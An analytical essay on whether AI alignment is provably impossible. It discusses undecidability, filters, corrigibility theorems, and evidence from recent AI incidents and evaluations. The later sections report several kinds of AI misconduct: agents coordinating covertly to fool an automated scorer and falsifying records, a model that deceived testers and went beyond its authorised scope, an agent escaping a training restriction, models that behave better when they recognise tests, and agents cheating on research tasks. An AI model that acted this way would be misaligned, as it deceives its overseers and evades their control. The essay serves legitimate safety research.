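If an AI system rewrites its own code, a safety certificate for the original may not cover the new version. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification by a rule that turns each program into its successor. He considers rules that make at least one safe program unsafe, and asks whether a given program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. Under his assumptions, the answer depends only on what the program computes, and it is yes for some programs and no for others. So Rice's theorem applies again, and no algorithm can answer the question for every program.

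He infers that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will have a safe successor, but one of his own examples refutes this inference. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the rule gives every program a successor that answers at most one input. The successor of a safe program is therefore always unsafe, and an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right.

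We can repair the inference by choosing a different rule. Suppose we have a set of safe programs that each only print a description of some M and w, and the rule turns each one into the corresponding program G. G is safe exactly when M runs for ever on w, so no algorithm can correctly predict for all of these programs whether the successor will be safe. The repaired result holds for some rules of self-modification, but not for all the rules in his theorem.

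Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general. This is too strong, as a small program shows. In the discussion under *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, the forum post that proposed a prize for an impossibility proof, one reader suspected that no program could understand and change its own code while guaranteeing that it would keep to given constraints. Another described a program that repeatedly alters its own code and then restores it.

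Suppose the original version prints 0 and the altered version prints 1. The program never stops changing what it computes, but we can prove that it will only ever print 0 or 1. The proof holds even if the same self-modification rule would make another program dangerous. The first reader replied that this example didn't refute his suspicion, just as a method for deciding whether some simple programs halt doesn't refute Turing's theorem. But Turing's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, while his suspicion was that no program of a certain kind could have a guarantee. One example refutes such a claim, although this program is far too simple to show that an AGI could have a guarantee.

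Gumbau Mezquita argues that using a second AGI to check the first doesn't help. A supervisor able to audit an AGI would have to be an AGI too, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on, while a weaker supervisor would miss some violations. But a weaker supervisor can ask the AGI for a proof that its next change is safe. Checking a proof takes much less ability than finding one, and the program that checks it never has to change. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this arrangement and notes that it prevents the AGI from taking safe actions if the proofs are too complex. He acknowledges that his theorem does not apply if the AGI can make only certain permitted changes, though it would then be less able to improve itself.

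### Why the lack of a universal check does not rule out a safe system

A designer has an easier task than a universal checker, which must handle every program, including G. The designer can choose a program and its proof together, and discard any program that is too hard to understand. Programmers routinely do this for halting. For example, they can prove that a loop will stop if it lowers a positive integer counter by one on each pass and exits when the counter reaches zero. Turing's theorem does not rule out such proofs.

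Yao claims to prove that for any list of alignment techniques, there is some policy that none of them can align. As stated, this is false if any safe policy exists, because one technique could be to replace the policy with the safe one. Even a corrected version would have the same limitation, since it would concern one policy that nobody has to build. Großmann cites several undecidability and complexity results to argue that alignment is not solvable, but grants that they describe the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

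A program can be unpredictable in one respect and predictable in another. For example, a program might look for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Nobody knows whether it will ever stop, because mathematicians haven't settled whether there is such a number, but anyone who reads the code can see that it will never open a floodgate. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) uses Turing's and Gödel's theorems to argue that powerful enough AI models will behave unpredictably. Even if general intelligence does make behaviour unpredictable, AGIs need not always be among the difficult programs, because an AGI could still be predictable in the respect being checked.

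Safety can sometimes be proved even for a system that can run any program. Suppose a computer runs whatever code people give it, but its only connection to a dam is a device that can report the water level and do nothing else. No program on that computer can open the floodgates through this connection.

These examples are much less helpful to developers who train large networks, since training does not produce a proof along with the network. Undecidability gives these developers a good reason not to expect a universal checker that can separate safe networks from unsafe ones. They would have to find proofs for their particular networks, add external limits on what the networks can do, or settle for less than proof.

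### The proposal to require machines that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no single method can check every possible AI for alignment. They conclude that developers should build AI from parts and operations that provably preserve alignment, and that every AI should be guaranteed to stop.

Their simplest design is a filter. They assume that somebody has written a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable. If the judge rejects the model's output, the filter replaces it with one that the judge accepts. Every output of the combined system is therefore acceptable to the judge, whatever model is inside it, provided that the model finishes running and produces an output to check.

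A feedforward network always finishes, but a language model running in a loop as an agent may not. Melo and colleagues suggest either a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps, or a penalty that accumulates until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter is more reliable because it works whether or not the agent responds to penalties.

They write that if a system is certain to halt, other properties, including alignment, become decidable, though halting doesn't ensure that the system is aligned. The claim about decidability needs another condition. Suppose a program receives a number n, simulates M on w for n steps, opens the floodgates if M has stopped by then, and otherwise does nothing. This program stops on every input, but whether any input makes it open the floodgates depends on whether M ever stops on w, which is undecidable.

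Limiting the length of the inputs solves this, because it leaves only finitely many cases to check. Melo and colleagues give 2^80 cases as a tractable scale. A machine that checked a billion billion cases a second would need two weeks to check them all, and they would cover only inputs of about ten characters. In practice, people would therefore have to rely on proofs or on the filter.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that requiring machines to halt does not remove the difficulty, because people could check any one finite machine, perhaps very slowly, but still could not certify safety across every finite configuration that self-modification might produce. This is a fair objection to a universal checker for halting machines. As long as self-modification cannot change the filter, the objection does not apply to it, because the filter works without checking the model.

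The filter's main weakness is its judge, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. A judge that recognises a command to open the floodgates is easy to write, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises every email that might persuade an engineer to open them.

Melo and colleagues compare halting to mortality. An AI that stops for good after a fixed number of steps does not persist, so the convergence version does not apply to it. But if people or other machines keep restarting it or building successors, the lineage may persist.

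### What a stronger theorem would have to show

Rice's theorem implies that for every checker, there is a program that the checker fails to classify correctly. Proving that the single-system form of certification is impossible would take a much stronger theorem, showing that no sufficiently capable system has a proof of safety that people could check, or any other sound demonstration they could follow. Proving the existence version would require showing that no such system is safe, and proving the construction version would require showing that people could not produce a safe one.

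The claim about proofs is false if safety only means never producing outputs on a definite list, because a capable model inside a working filter would be a counterexample. Anyone trying to prove the claim would need a more demanding definition of safety, such as human survival, which a filter can't check from outputs alone. The proof would then need premises about how outputs affect the world, which computability theory doesn't provide. Even if such a theorem ruled out mathematical proofs of safety, people might still have good evidence that a system was 99.9 per cent likely to be safe, so the guarantee version would need a further argument.

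Undecidability can't establish that no aligned AGI can exist, because the proof that no checker is right about every AGI starts by assuming a safe one exists. Some people have looked to the limits of prediction instead. The reader who doubted that a self-modifying program could keep to constraints suggested that an aligned AGI might have to predict its own effects on the world, including its own future behaviour, and that this might be impossible in general. To prove impossibility this way, someone would have to show that alignment requires such prediction. A filter, for example, can block a forbidden command without predicting when the model will produce it.

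Landry instead cites the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who showed that no general method can tell whether an algorithm could be made simpler. Landry claims that most algorithms are already as simple as possible, so nobody can predict their results with less computation than running them takes. He infers that no AGI can predict the world well enough to keep its goals from drifting towards what its hardware needs. One reader objected that many programs could be simpler, since anyone can add a useless line to a program.

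A short program can also do a lot of work. The shortest program that adds the numbers from 1 to a billion might add them one at a time, but a person can get the answer by multiplying a billion by a billion and one and halving the result.

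## Ways to show that alignment is possible

Some of the five versions of the impossibility claim are much easier to disprove than others. Showing that a single aligned AGI is possible in principle would disprove the existence version. Disproving the construction, certification or guarantee version requires a method or an argument that people can actually produce. Some evolutionary models already show how the convergence version could fail, but someone would still have to show that a real AGI could fit such a model.

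### The argument from kind people

The quickest argument against the existence version runs as follows:

1. Humans are general intelligences.
2. Some of them care about other people and would not kill everyone if they could.
3. How a person behaves depends on physical processes in the brain and body, which a computer could in principle imitate. Such a program is an emulation.
4. An emulation of a suitable person would therefore be an AGI, and it would be aligned if the target is human survival.

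The reader who answered the proposal for an impossibility prize had in mind brain emulations running at 10,000 times human speed, which would live through a year in about 53 minutes. A reader of another forum post, *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible*, also cited brain emulations as an objection to the title's claim.

The argument doesn't need the extra speed, because an emulation of a well-educated adult would already meet the ten-domain definition of AGI. It also doesn't matter that nobody has emulated a human brain, since the existence version also covers AGIs that people can't build. Someone could deny the third step by holding that minds depend on something no computer can imitate. Another reader replied that the person could then be a component of the system, though it is doubtful whether a machine with a living person inside counts as artificial.

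Defenders of substrate-needs convergence object that silicon is very different from living tissue. Ellen adds that a scanned brain running on hardware would no longer feel as humans do, because emotions depend on hormones and other molecules. But survival depends on how the emulation behaves, and a good emulation would include the effects of hormones on behaviour. Ellen also expects selection to change the emulations gradually until they suit their hardware. That would take time, so it could defend the convergence version but not the existence version. Ellen can still say that an emulation in a data centre that people maintain isn't self-sufficient machinery. The emulation would then not refute the existence version for AGI in his sense, and critics would need a different example.

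Another reply is that greater power brings new temptations. The prize proposal suggested that a moral person who is safe at 10,000 times human speed might fail at 20,000 or 30,000. *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible* argued that corporations and countries are restrained more by lack of power than by alignment, and that countries usually declare independence once they are able to. A critic answered that most people are not especially obedient, but would not exterminate everyone else if they had the power.

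The two of them had different targets in mind, obedience and survival. A colony that declares independence has stopped obeying, but it need not want anyone dead. If the target is survival, one emulation that stays safe at 10,000 times human speed is a counterexample to the existence version, even if it would be unsafe at 30,000. The reply does support the guarantee version, because people who keep making an AGI more powerful cannot assume that it will keep behaving as before.

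Humans are also not reliably safe with absolute power. Dictators have killed millions even though they needed soldiers and farmers, and an emulation that could replace them with machines would have less reason to hold back. It would also lead a very strange life, since at 10,000 times human speed an hour's conversation with an ordinary person would seem to last more than a year. Dictators are a poor sample of humanity, because ruthless people are more likely to seize power, but nobody knows how a kind person would behave after centuries of living this way. This uncertainty is a good reason to doubt that people could pick a safe person in advance, which supports the certification and guarantee versions. The existence version would be true only if every possible person turned murderous, however kind they were at first.

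One reader concluded that, because humans exist, an impossibility proof would have to be limited to a particular kind of AI. He compared this to a warning against atom bombs that does not cover hydrogen bombs. A proof limited to large neural networks would still matter a great deal, because developers are building them.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

A kind emulation would refute the existence version without telling anyone how to build an aligned AGI or how to check one. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to do both. Their approach has three parts:

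- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. Other people can check the proof.

Suppose an AI controls a diabetic patient's insulin pump. The world model predicts how each dose changes the patient's blood sugar, the specification sets the lowest and highest acceptable levels, and the verifier proves that the AI's doses keep it between those levels. If the model leaves out exercise, which also lowers blood sugar, the patient can collapse after a run even though the proof is valid. If the specification leaves out the upper level, an AI that never delivers insulin would still pass verification.

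The guarantee therefore depends on the model and the specification, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. They use a simple bound to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an AI that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The guarantee version concerns the long run, where this lower bound falls to zero, as with a constant hazard rate, unless the model keeps getting more accurate.

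Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A simulator that nobody can interpret ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. But physics alone isn't enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells. People are especially hard to model, so instead of predicting exactly what someone will do, the model can list everything they might do, and the verifier can require safety in every case. A longer list makes the proof cover more cases, but it also makes it harder for a useful AI to pass.

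Großmann objects that a sufficiently accurate world model is a strong assumption in open and changing environments. Even accurate predictions may not be enough, because errors in a system's observations, memory or evaluation of plans can also lead to unsafe decisions (Yu, *Towards Safe World Models*, 2026). *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests that agents could refine their world models as they learn and build a simpler symbolic version for a verifier to analyse.

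Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if this is possible, so are accurate world models. But an AI may be able to predict that one plan will work even if nobody can predict all the harm it might do. The harm that worries Ellen comes from side effects that no AI planned.

They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes these explicit. This is an advantage because critics can then look for false assumptions. Anyone who supplied all three parts for an AGI, with a sound model and a specification that included human survival, would refute the construction version and the single-system form of certification. So far this is a research programme, and the existing parts are for much narrower systems, such as aircraft controllers.

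### A theorem about corrigible agents

Some researchers aim for corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that definitions vary. Nate Soares and colleagues also require an AI not to deceive its programmers and to tend to repair broken safety measures. Elliott Thornley requires only that it shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, not try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman proved that a safety layer can make even very advanced agents corrigible, as long as no forces in their universe are hostile enough to break the layer.

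Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a later result about a game between a human and an AI assistant. The assistant can disable its off switch and act, wait for the human to approve the action or switch it off, or switch itself off. The theorem has these premises:

1. The game lasts one round, and waiting is always possible and never damages the switch.
2. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five scores, for deference, keeping the switch working, truthfulness, low impact and usefulness. Deference scores +1 for waiting and −1 for either alternative.
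3. Usefulness always lies between −B and B, for some fixed number B.
4. The weights α₁ to α₅ are positive, in descending order, and far enough apart: α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅, α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅, and α₄ > 2Bα₅/c, where c is the smallest penalty for having any impact.
5. The assistant always has something truthful to say that keeps the impact penalty at zero.

Every optimal assistant therefore waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and incurs no impact penalty. For example, if B is 1, c is 0.5, and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, acting without approval scores at most −10 + 6 + 1, or −3, even if the assistant is truthful and as useful as possible. Waiting scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1, or −2, even if everything else goes badly, so it always beats acting without approval. If usefulness had no upper limit, a large enough reward could outweigh any fixed weight on deference.

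Nayebi leaves the fifth premise implicit. The premise is doubtful, since a useful approved action may well have some impact whatever the assistant says, but the conclusion about waiting doesn't depend on it.

The same paper contains an impossibility theorem. If an agent that maximises expected reward can permanently replace its rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any real reward, it will do so. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can make agents corrigible in every environment that allows this. Nayebi's solution is to keep the five scores separate, but the assistant still maximises their sum, which is a single number. The possibility theorem is consistent with the impossibility theorem mainly because its game gives the assistant no way to tamper with its rewards.

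Corrigibility is also a different goal from human survival. Nayebi proves that a corrigible assistant can do harm if the human approves every request. For example, it could truthfully ask for permission to release a deadly virus, and release it once the human agrees. To show that people benefit overall, Nayebi has to assume that they switch the assistant off whenever they should expect its action to be worse than shutting it down.

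A second theorem extends the result to many rounds and to copies that the assistant makes of itself, and allows for small errors in training and planning. But it requires the assistant to care very little about the future. Let γ be the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. Nayebi says the conditions can hold for γ below one third in the best case, but the true limit is stricter. Avoiding impact in one round gains at most α₄, while the proof allows for a loss in later rounds of more than 8α₄ × γ/(1 − γ), because the first three weights all exceed α₄. The gain can outweigh this loss only if γ is below one ninth. Nayebi suggests capping rewards for higher values of γ, but an equal cap on every round also shrinks the benefit of behaving safely now.

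The theorem's upper limit on the chance of failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds, T, because it multiplies the errors by 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1). When γ is 1/20, this factor is about 540 billion for ten rounds. The errors would have to be tiny for the theorem to guarantee anything, so it does little to counter the guarantee version.

Nayebi also claims that a verifier can quickly decide whether any AI has exactly zero chance of violating corrigibility within a limited number of steps. This is probably false. An AI could fill in a huge sudoku at random and disobey only if the result is correct. Its chance of disobeying is zero exactly when the sudoku has no solution, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method can determine whether every sudoku has one. But repeated trials can show that the chance of a violation is probably small.

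### Training an AI without goals

Even a theorem about an agent's scores would not show developers how to train an AI that maximises them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train an AI that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no stake in what happens as a result. The AI learns from a fixed set of data, and its training never rewards it for the consequences of its predictions. A guardrail withholds answers that it predicts would make harm too likely.

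Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous behind this guardrail. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few possible predictors do this, and that nothing in training pushes towards those few. The theorem depends on both claims, and they support the first with plausibility arguments. Their design also requires a program that separates observations from things people merely said. They specify what this program must do but don't supply it.

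The theorem does not cover misuse or honest mistakes. It also measures danger by what someone could reasonably expect from the data, so the predictor may miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. If the assumptions hold, the theorem would help refute the construction version for AI that only makes predictions, but not for self-sufficient machinery.

In contrast, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) presents simple models in which catastrophe stays possible even when researchers can enforce strong guarantees. The two results are compatible because a possible catastrophe may still be very improbable. The paper notes that estimating its probability would require stronger assumptions about training.

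### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem might be solvable. Others answer that the lack of such a proof is no evidence of impossibility. The history of powered flight gives their view some support. In 1900 nobody had proved that people could build a powered aeroplane, and the Wright brothers showed that it was possible by flying one in 1903.

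Kind people show that a general intelligence can care about others, much as birds showed that something heavier than air can fly. But birds did not show that people could build a flying machine, and inventors who copied their flapping wings mostly failed. An example from nature can refute the claim that something cannot exist and still leave open for centuries whether people can build it.

Inventors of perpetual motion machines failed for centuries, as did inventors of flying machines, so failure alone could not show which problem was impossible. The law of conservation of energy, which physicists worked out in the 1840s, distinguished the two by explaining why every perpetual motion machine had failed. The Paris Academy of Sciences had stopped examining such machines in 1775, along with attempts to square the circle, trisect the angle and double the cube. Mathematicians did not prove until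 the nineteenth century that the three geometrical problems were unsolvable with ruler and compass. The Academy was right about all four problems, but it would have been wrong if it had treated flying machines the same way.

Ellen argues that the Wright brothers could test how often their aeroplane crashed, but could not have guaranteed that aeroplanes would be safe for society in the long run. Within 42 years, aeroplanes were dropping nuclear bombs. So people can solve an engineering problem while something like the guarantee version remains true of the technology. Ellen adds that people decide which aeroplanes to build, whereas self-sufficient machinery would build itself.

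The burden of proof for permission to build AGI is also different from the burden of proof for claims about whether alignment is possible. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently risky AI to show that it is safe, as makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants must. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. A city can reasonably refuse a permit to a builder who cannot show that a bridge will stand, but the refusal is not evidence that safe bridges are impossible. Similarly, Yampolskiy's observation may justify restrictions on AGI without making any impossibility claim more likely. The comparison is limited because engineers could learn from collapsed bridges, but no one would be left to learn from an AGI failure that caused extinction.

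The post *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible* claims that an outcome of infinite value might exist, that even a tiny chance of it would outweigh everything else, and that any AGI that realised this would become uncontrollable. When critics objected, the author tried to put the whole burden of proof on them by asking them to prove that no such outcome exists. But failing to disprove an idea doesn't show that it makes sense or has a positive probability. Even if it does, one critic noted, an action might have some chance of both an infinitely good and an infinitely bad outcome, which would make its expected value undefined. An AGI could also, like Nayebi's assistant, have a limit on how much it values any outcome.

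People can investigate whether alignment is possible or impossible without first agreeing on who has the burden of proof. When a reader asked whether the proposed ten-million-dollar prize would also go to someone who proved that alignment was possible, the writer agreed that it should. Ellen similarly argued that funders who had bet tens of millions of dollars that a solution exists should spend a few million on finding out whether there is none.

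## Which observations could count as evidence

No proof has settled any of the main disputes, so people also look for evidence in how AI systems behave. An observation can help decide between "impossible" and "merely hard" only if it is more probable under one hypothesis than the other. A chatbot insulting a user is almost no evidence, because we would expect some rude chatbots under either hypothesis.

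Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be impossible or merely hard before developers try a new training method on a powerful model. This person gives the method a 0.8 chance of working on that model if alignment is merely hard, and a 0.4 chance if it is impossible. The second figure isn't zero because a method can work on one model and fail on its successors. In 200 such trials, split evenly between the two hypotheses, the method would work in 80 of the 100 where alignment is merely hard and 40 of the 100 where it is impossible. If the method works, the probability that alignment is impossible therefore falls to 40/120, or one third. If it fails, the probability rises to 60/80, or three quarters. If both chances had been 0.8, neither result would have changed the probability.

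Anyone who would dismiss a success as irrelevant can't treat a failure as support for impossibility. Writing down the chance of a success under each hypothesis before the test also helps, because almost any result looks predictable afterwards. A second success with the same two chances would lower the probability of impossibility to one fifth, but only if the second test were independent of the first. Once a method has worked on one model, most people would expect it to work on a slightly larger one, whichever hypothesis is true.

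"Impossible" also has to refer to one of the five versions. A single aligned AGI would refute the existence version, but no number of misaligned systems can prove it. Evidence from current AI systems mostly concerns the construction and certification versions, and some premises behind the guarantee and convergence versions.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose testers give an AI n independent tasks and it fails none. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5 per cent when p is 3/n. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. At any higher rate, the testers would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure.

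A million trials without a failure put an upper bound of three in a million on the failure rate. If the AI then takes a billion actions, that bound allows about 3,000 failures. The true rate may be zero, but the trials cannot show that, and Agarwal's theorem about finite observations leads to a similar conclusion. The bound also assumes that the AI's later actions resemble the trials. The count restarts with each new model unless there is reason to think that the new model fails no more often than the old one.

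A clean record is even weaker evidence if the AI can tell when it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported on training two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from users. One model's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models' reasoning also mentioned more often that they were being tested, and further experiments showed that this recognition itself made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests. Großmann cites a newer experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, who trained models on texts describing evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that familiarity with tests can make a model look safer than it is.

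Suppose an AI recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well when it does. Only 100,000 of the million clean trials then give information about how it behaves when it thinks a situation is real. The upper bound on its failure rate in those situations rises to three in 100,000, or 30,000 failures in a billion actions. If the AI recognises every test, the trials provide no bound for those situations.

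### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considered this problem before most of the recent evidence existed. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three kinds of scenario:

- Optimistic: existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and there is very little chance that a safety failure will cause a catastrophe.
- Intermediate: catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
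- Pessimistic: safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem", because people cannot control or dictate values to a system that is broadly more capable than they are.

The pessimistic scenario is close to the construction version. Anthropic says a key sign of it would be that techniques for making AI safer fail, and that better ways of measuring safety would make it possible to convince other people. It warns that the signs may be sudden and hard to spot, and that developers should assume they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have sufficient evidence that they are not.

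Failed alignment techniques are fairly weak evidence by themselves that alignment is impossible, but they would be stronger evidence if many unrelated ones failed for the same reason, as perpetual motion machines did.

Passing an alignment test can be ambiguous too. Anthropic expects that, if its research goes well, it will produce models that appear aligned even in very hard tests, including "honeypots" that tempt a model to misbehave. Such a model might be aligned, or it might be pretending to be. If both kinds of model are equally likely to pass, a pass doesn't change the odds that the model is aligned. Anthropic thinks researchers could perhaps tell them apart through mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a neural network performs, but that even this would be very difficult.

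As of October 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised version of these scenarios, but its researchers have produced new evidence about whether AI safety techniques work.

### Repairing known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests meant to bypass safety training. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and trained small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, trying to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks with training runs of about half an hour each. They could not use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

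Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark hidden for each failure. In all ten cases, a model trained with the agents' leading method did better on the hidden benchmark than the untrained model. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in simulated conversations with an automated auditor.

Some of these reductions were modest. In two of the runs on flattery, the best method closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The agents also cheated in at least 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method in the hope that it would score higher by chance. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts, but add that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

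The study is relevant to the construction version, though most of it concerns models far weaker than any AGI. Even someone who thinks that nobody can align an AGI could expect researchers to make a small model less sycophantic. If the result had a 95 per cent chance of occurring if alignment is merely hard, and an 85 per cent chance if it is impossible, it would lower the probability that alignment is impossible only from 50 to about 47 per cent.

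A second experiment in the same study is more relevant because it used a weaker AI to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had already had some training on alignment-related data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on an audit of all ten failures. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. If AIs could keep improving their successors this way, people might be able to align systems that are too capable for humans to train directly. But the two models were close in ability, and one success does not show that the method would work at every later step.

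Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach also needs a measure of each failure. Nobody can write a benchmark for an unnoticed failure, and some failures may appear only after an agent has been working for days. Ellen is mainly concerned about side effects that nobody measures, so this evidence has little bearing on his argument.

### The Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is probably the most striking evidence on the other side. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, looking for the answers to their test. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she reports instead that about 1,200 agents,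 which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of those were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the others.

Cotra was right to revise her view of what current agents might do, because she had thought such cooperation unlikely. Whether the attack makes it more likely that alignment is impossible is a separate question. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, hard or impossible, and that an incident like this had a 0.1 chance of happening if alignment is easy, 0.5 if it is hard and 0.6 if it is impossible.

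| Hypothesis | Before the incident | After the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 33% | 8% |
| Hard | 33% | 42% |
| Impossible | 33% | 50% |

The probability of "impossible" rises a lot, but nearly all of the increase comes from "easy". The odds of "impossible" against "hard" only move from 1:1 to 6:5. Other people would choose different numbers, but they would probably agree that the attack is much stronger evidence against Anthropic's optimistic scenario than for its pessimistic one.

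One reader of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on offline machines. That might have prevented the attack, in which case the attack is evidence of poor precautions. But it would not have removed the agents' tendency to cheat, which is the part that bears on the construction version.

Cotra thinks AI agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within six months. If she is right, people have less time to solve alignment, but her forecast could be true whether or not a solution exists.

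The investigation also bears on the certification version. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) explains that the investigators depended heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, because they did not have time to read all the records themselves. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Cotra also found that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. People who rely on such records and on help from such models can't be sure what an AI has done, though other ways of checking might still work.

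### Does more capability bring more failures?

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It did not always report its actions accurately and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to give up before finishing. According to OpenAI's head of safety systems, it is difficult to train an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted limits.

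If models exceeded their limits more often with every gain in capability, whatever developers tried, this would be good evidence for the construction version. The record so far is mixed. Although GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it was more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised scope in OpenAI's own evaluations. But its reasoning was harder to monitor, which makes certification harder even if its behaviour improved.

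The UK government's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result from a different test. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in a simulation, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on other organisations' software. So the same model looks better or worse than its predecessor depending on the test, and two or three models are too few to show a trend.

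OpenAI found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it. This is a success for testing, but it does little to refute the certification version, because one clear failure is enough to show that a model is misaligned. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company will keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. If the resulting model is just as persistent but stays within its limits, including in tests it was not trained on, developers will have shown that persistence and respect for limits are compatible at this level of capability.

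Another incident gives some idea of how quickly people can respond. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline got round a restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, a monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the training run ended about two and a half hours later. Ellen argues that corrections to AGI will come too late. This correction was slow but apparently came soon enough to prevent serious harm, though people would have less time to respond to faster or better hidden misbehaviour.

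OpenAI has said that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. This is a judgement about whether solutions will come in time, and it could be correct even if all five versions are false.

### Drift in agents that learn from experience

The convergence version relies partly on the idea that AI systems will drift away from whatever values people give them. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested whether language models drift as they learn from their own experience. In one experiment, they trained a small model to use a programming tool on mathematics problems, then showed it the results of its earlier attempts at easy ones. A correct answer to an easy problem added 1.2 points, while using the tool subtracted 0.7 and reasoning without it subtracted only 0.2. Skipping the tool on problems the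 model could solve anyway therefore doubled its net score from 0.5 to 1 point.

The model then skipped the tool on hard problems too, where it often needed it. Over five rounds, the version trained by reinforcement learning went from using the tool on 57.3 per cent of hard problems to 17.2 per cent, and its accuracy on them fell from 59.2 to 45.2 per cent. A version without the extra training still used the tool on 24.8 per cent of them, down from 45.2 per cent.

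In another experiment, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude. Colluders gained if enough agents joined them and lost otherwise. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion spread over three rounds, even among agents trained to avoid it. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. In a third experiment, on bargaining, models trained to stick to an assigned role rarely departed from it over six rounds, while models without this training departed from it more and more.

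These experiments support the premise that experience can wear away trained behaviour, and so make the guarantee version somewhat more plausible. But whether drift happened depended on what the environment rewarded, much as selection in Lo and Zhao's model depends on whom people help. Anyone who thinks drift must happen in every environment has to explain why people could not arrange the rewards differently.

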